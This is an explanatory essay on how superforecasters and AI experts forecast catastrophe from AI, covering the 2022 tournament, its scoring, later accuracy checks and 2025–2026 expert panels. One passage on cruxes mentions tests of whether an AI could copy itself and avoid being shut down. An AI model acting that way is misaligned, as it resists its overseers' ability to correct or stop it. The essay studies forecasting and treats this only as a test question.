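The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or related subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The two groups worked together later in the four-stage process. The organizers gave prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations.

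Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and the probability that it would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
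|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Felix's 10 percent is close to the experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100, while Nora's 1 percent is about half the superforecasters'.

Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Some participants offered a simpler explanation in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They found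 the written discussions slow and tiring, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

The experts may also have been unusual. According to figures readers quoted from the full report, 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave a high probability to disaster from AI also tended to give high probabilities to disasters from pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a general tendency to expect danger.

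The smallest numbers in the table deserve little trust. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. The effect is probably weaker among people who are used to probabilities, but nobody has measured how much weaker. Karger told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

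### Rewards for predicting other people's forecasts

The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasters. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. An expert who gave a catastrophe a 12 percent probability could therefore earn a good score by predicting that the superforecasters' median would be about 2 percent, without changing her own estimate.

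People with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82 percent. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 3 percent, a quarter of the median for all AI experts. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts were correlated with skill at predicting catastrophes, this would favor the lower estimates.

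That inference is weak, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting one another, and that both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

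Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This mistake might reflect poor judgment more generally, but someone can misjudge how many people share an opinion and still be right to hold it.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

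Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm.

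Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
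| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. The experts did better, but both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

Forecasts about the cost of training AI failed early too. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted after the tournament that the price of computing power was already outside the participants' 90 percent range.

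Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

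### What the missing correlation shows

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

The institute's result doesn't show whether short-run accuracy transfers to forecasts of catastrophe. Testing that would require comparing forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run accuracy, and nobody knows yet whose long-run forecasts are accurate. The institute measured the correlation between short-run accuracy and a particular opinion. That correlation can be zero even when transfer is perfect.

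Suppose the right probability of an AI catastrophe is 3 percent, and people who forecast well in the short run also forecast well in the long run. The best forecasters all say about 3 percent. Of the worst, half say 0.3 percent and half say 30 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the low and high errors cancel out, so accuracy does not correlate with the size of the estimate. But the best forecasters would agree with each other more than the worst do. It would be worth checking whether they do, although people can also agree on a wrong number.

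A clear correlation wouldn't have proved transfer either. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who expects little to change would do well on such questions and probably also give AI catastrophe a low probability. The correlation could then come from this expectation alone, which might be right about carbon capture and wrong about AI.

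The tournament could also easily have missed a modest relation. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. Luck widens this range. If three-quarters of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions came from luck, the measured correlation would be only half as strong as the correlation with actual skill, so a correlation with skill of up to about 0.3 could go unnoticed. Many of the questions also depended on the same developments, so luck matters more than it would with 38 independent questions.

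Participants' skill probably didn't vary much, since the organizers had recruited people with good records or specialist knowledge. It is hard to learn how height affects success at basketball by comparing professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, comparing good forecasters with each other is little help in judging whether a good forecaster deserves more trust than a poor one.

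People with very different long-run views also gave similar short-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If Nora and Felix give the same answers to every short-run question, they will get the same score, whichever of them is right about catastrophe.

Given the null result, a listener who gave extra weight to the most accurate participants would reach roughly the same estimate of AI risk as one who weighted everyone equally. She therefore can't use short-run scores from this tournament to choose between Nora and Felix. This counts against citing superforecasters' records as a reason to prefer their low estimates. One reader of the announcement also pointed out that Samotsvety, despite its excellent record elsewhere, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average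 superforecaster.

### Whether mistakes about AI should count for more

Averaging over all 38 questions gives a mistake about hydrogen the same weight as a mistake about AI when judging forecasts of AI catastrophe. This seems wrong, because the questions about AI are much more similar to the question of AI catastrophe. The experts gave the four AI results probabilities about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these factors would multiply, and the record would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

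The four events were not independent, since all of them happened because language models improved faster than most people expected. If we treat them as one surprise, to which the experts gave a probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent, the record favors the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is between this and the one that assumes independence, and is probably much closer to 2.5 to 1.

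Faster progress does matter to forecasts of catastrophe. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the world as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent.

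These figures also limit how much the mistakes about progress can explain. If a superforecaster who holds both of her group's median views became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, her probability of extinction would rise only to 1 percent, half of what the experts gave without that assumption. To reach the experts' number, she would also have to change her mind about how dangerous AGI would be, which test scores and Olympiad medals don't directly measure. Her mistakes about progress might be a sign that she underestimates AI more generally, but whether they are is another question about transfer.

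The success of the simple algorithms shows how misleading a good average score can be. An algorithm that always predicts no change beat most participants, and it would give human extinction a probability of 0. Its record on hydrogen prices and weapons is not evidence for that probability, because it would predict no change whatever the evidence about AI.

### Why the two groups disagree

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with sharply different views work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts.

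The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

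The strict definition wasn't the main cause of the gap. When the researchers asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humans within five years, the skeptics' median forecast was 1 percent and the concerned group's was 32 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

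The researchers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of existential catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments did, and concerned participants said they would be less worried if years passed without one. But the answer would on average reduce the gap between the estimates of a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

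Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group and the skeptics disagree mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which helps explain why short-run records are so uninformative here. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40 and 30 percent, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

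The groups also reasoned from different historical patterns. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived. Questions that resolve within a few years mostly test the skeptics' pattern in conditions where it works well. They don't test the pattern of extinctions, because no AI has yet surpassed humans in intelligence as humans surpassed those species.

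### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Sarma and colleagues point out that asking the same people repeatedly helps to separate real changes of mind from changes in who answers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, which used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe of more than 10 percent of people dying within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe, depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

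| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and ignored the scenarios in between would put the probability of catastrophe at 4 percent if she gave rapid progress a 25 percent chance, and at 8 percent if she gave it a 75 percent chance. Splitting the forecast this way lets people use the outcomes already known to correct their views on progress, without claiming a track record in forecasting catastrophe.

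The panel's best-known figure for rapid progress can't serve as this probability. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best described the state of AI. Someone could make that prediction while being sure that the scenario wouldn't happen. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had presented the figure as an ordinary probability and corrected its report after critics noticed.

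Other surveys show how much the definition of catastrophe matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but such an outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the institute's surveys, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 800 million people. The institute's panel also considered a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it a 70 percent chance by 2050, which was more pessimistic than the median expert's 62 percent.

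The choice of experts matters too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to study them. Statements by prominent individuals are weaker evidence than either kind of survey, because journalists choose whom to quote. In September 2026, for example, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more.

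Some short-run questions about AI are poor measures of what people expect it to do. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2027, and superforecasters gave similar answers. Many panelists who gave high probabilities cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Many who gave low probabilities cited the prize's rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to find a solution soon and still give a low probability.

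A question about software is a clearer test, and AI progressed faster on it than the typical panelist expected. In spring 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new model.

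Superforecasters have since changed their forecasts more than experts have. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale of how important technologies are, rose by 0.39 points, while the experts' rose by 0.20. Assuming AGI arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it slightly earlier than experts do, with a median date of 2047 compared with 2050. The old pattern, in which superforecasters expected slower progress than experts, has therefore largely disappeared on this panel.

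More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he has, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far a group that turns out to be right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100.
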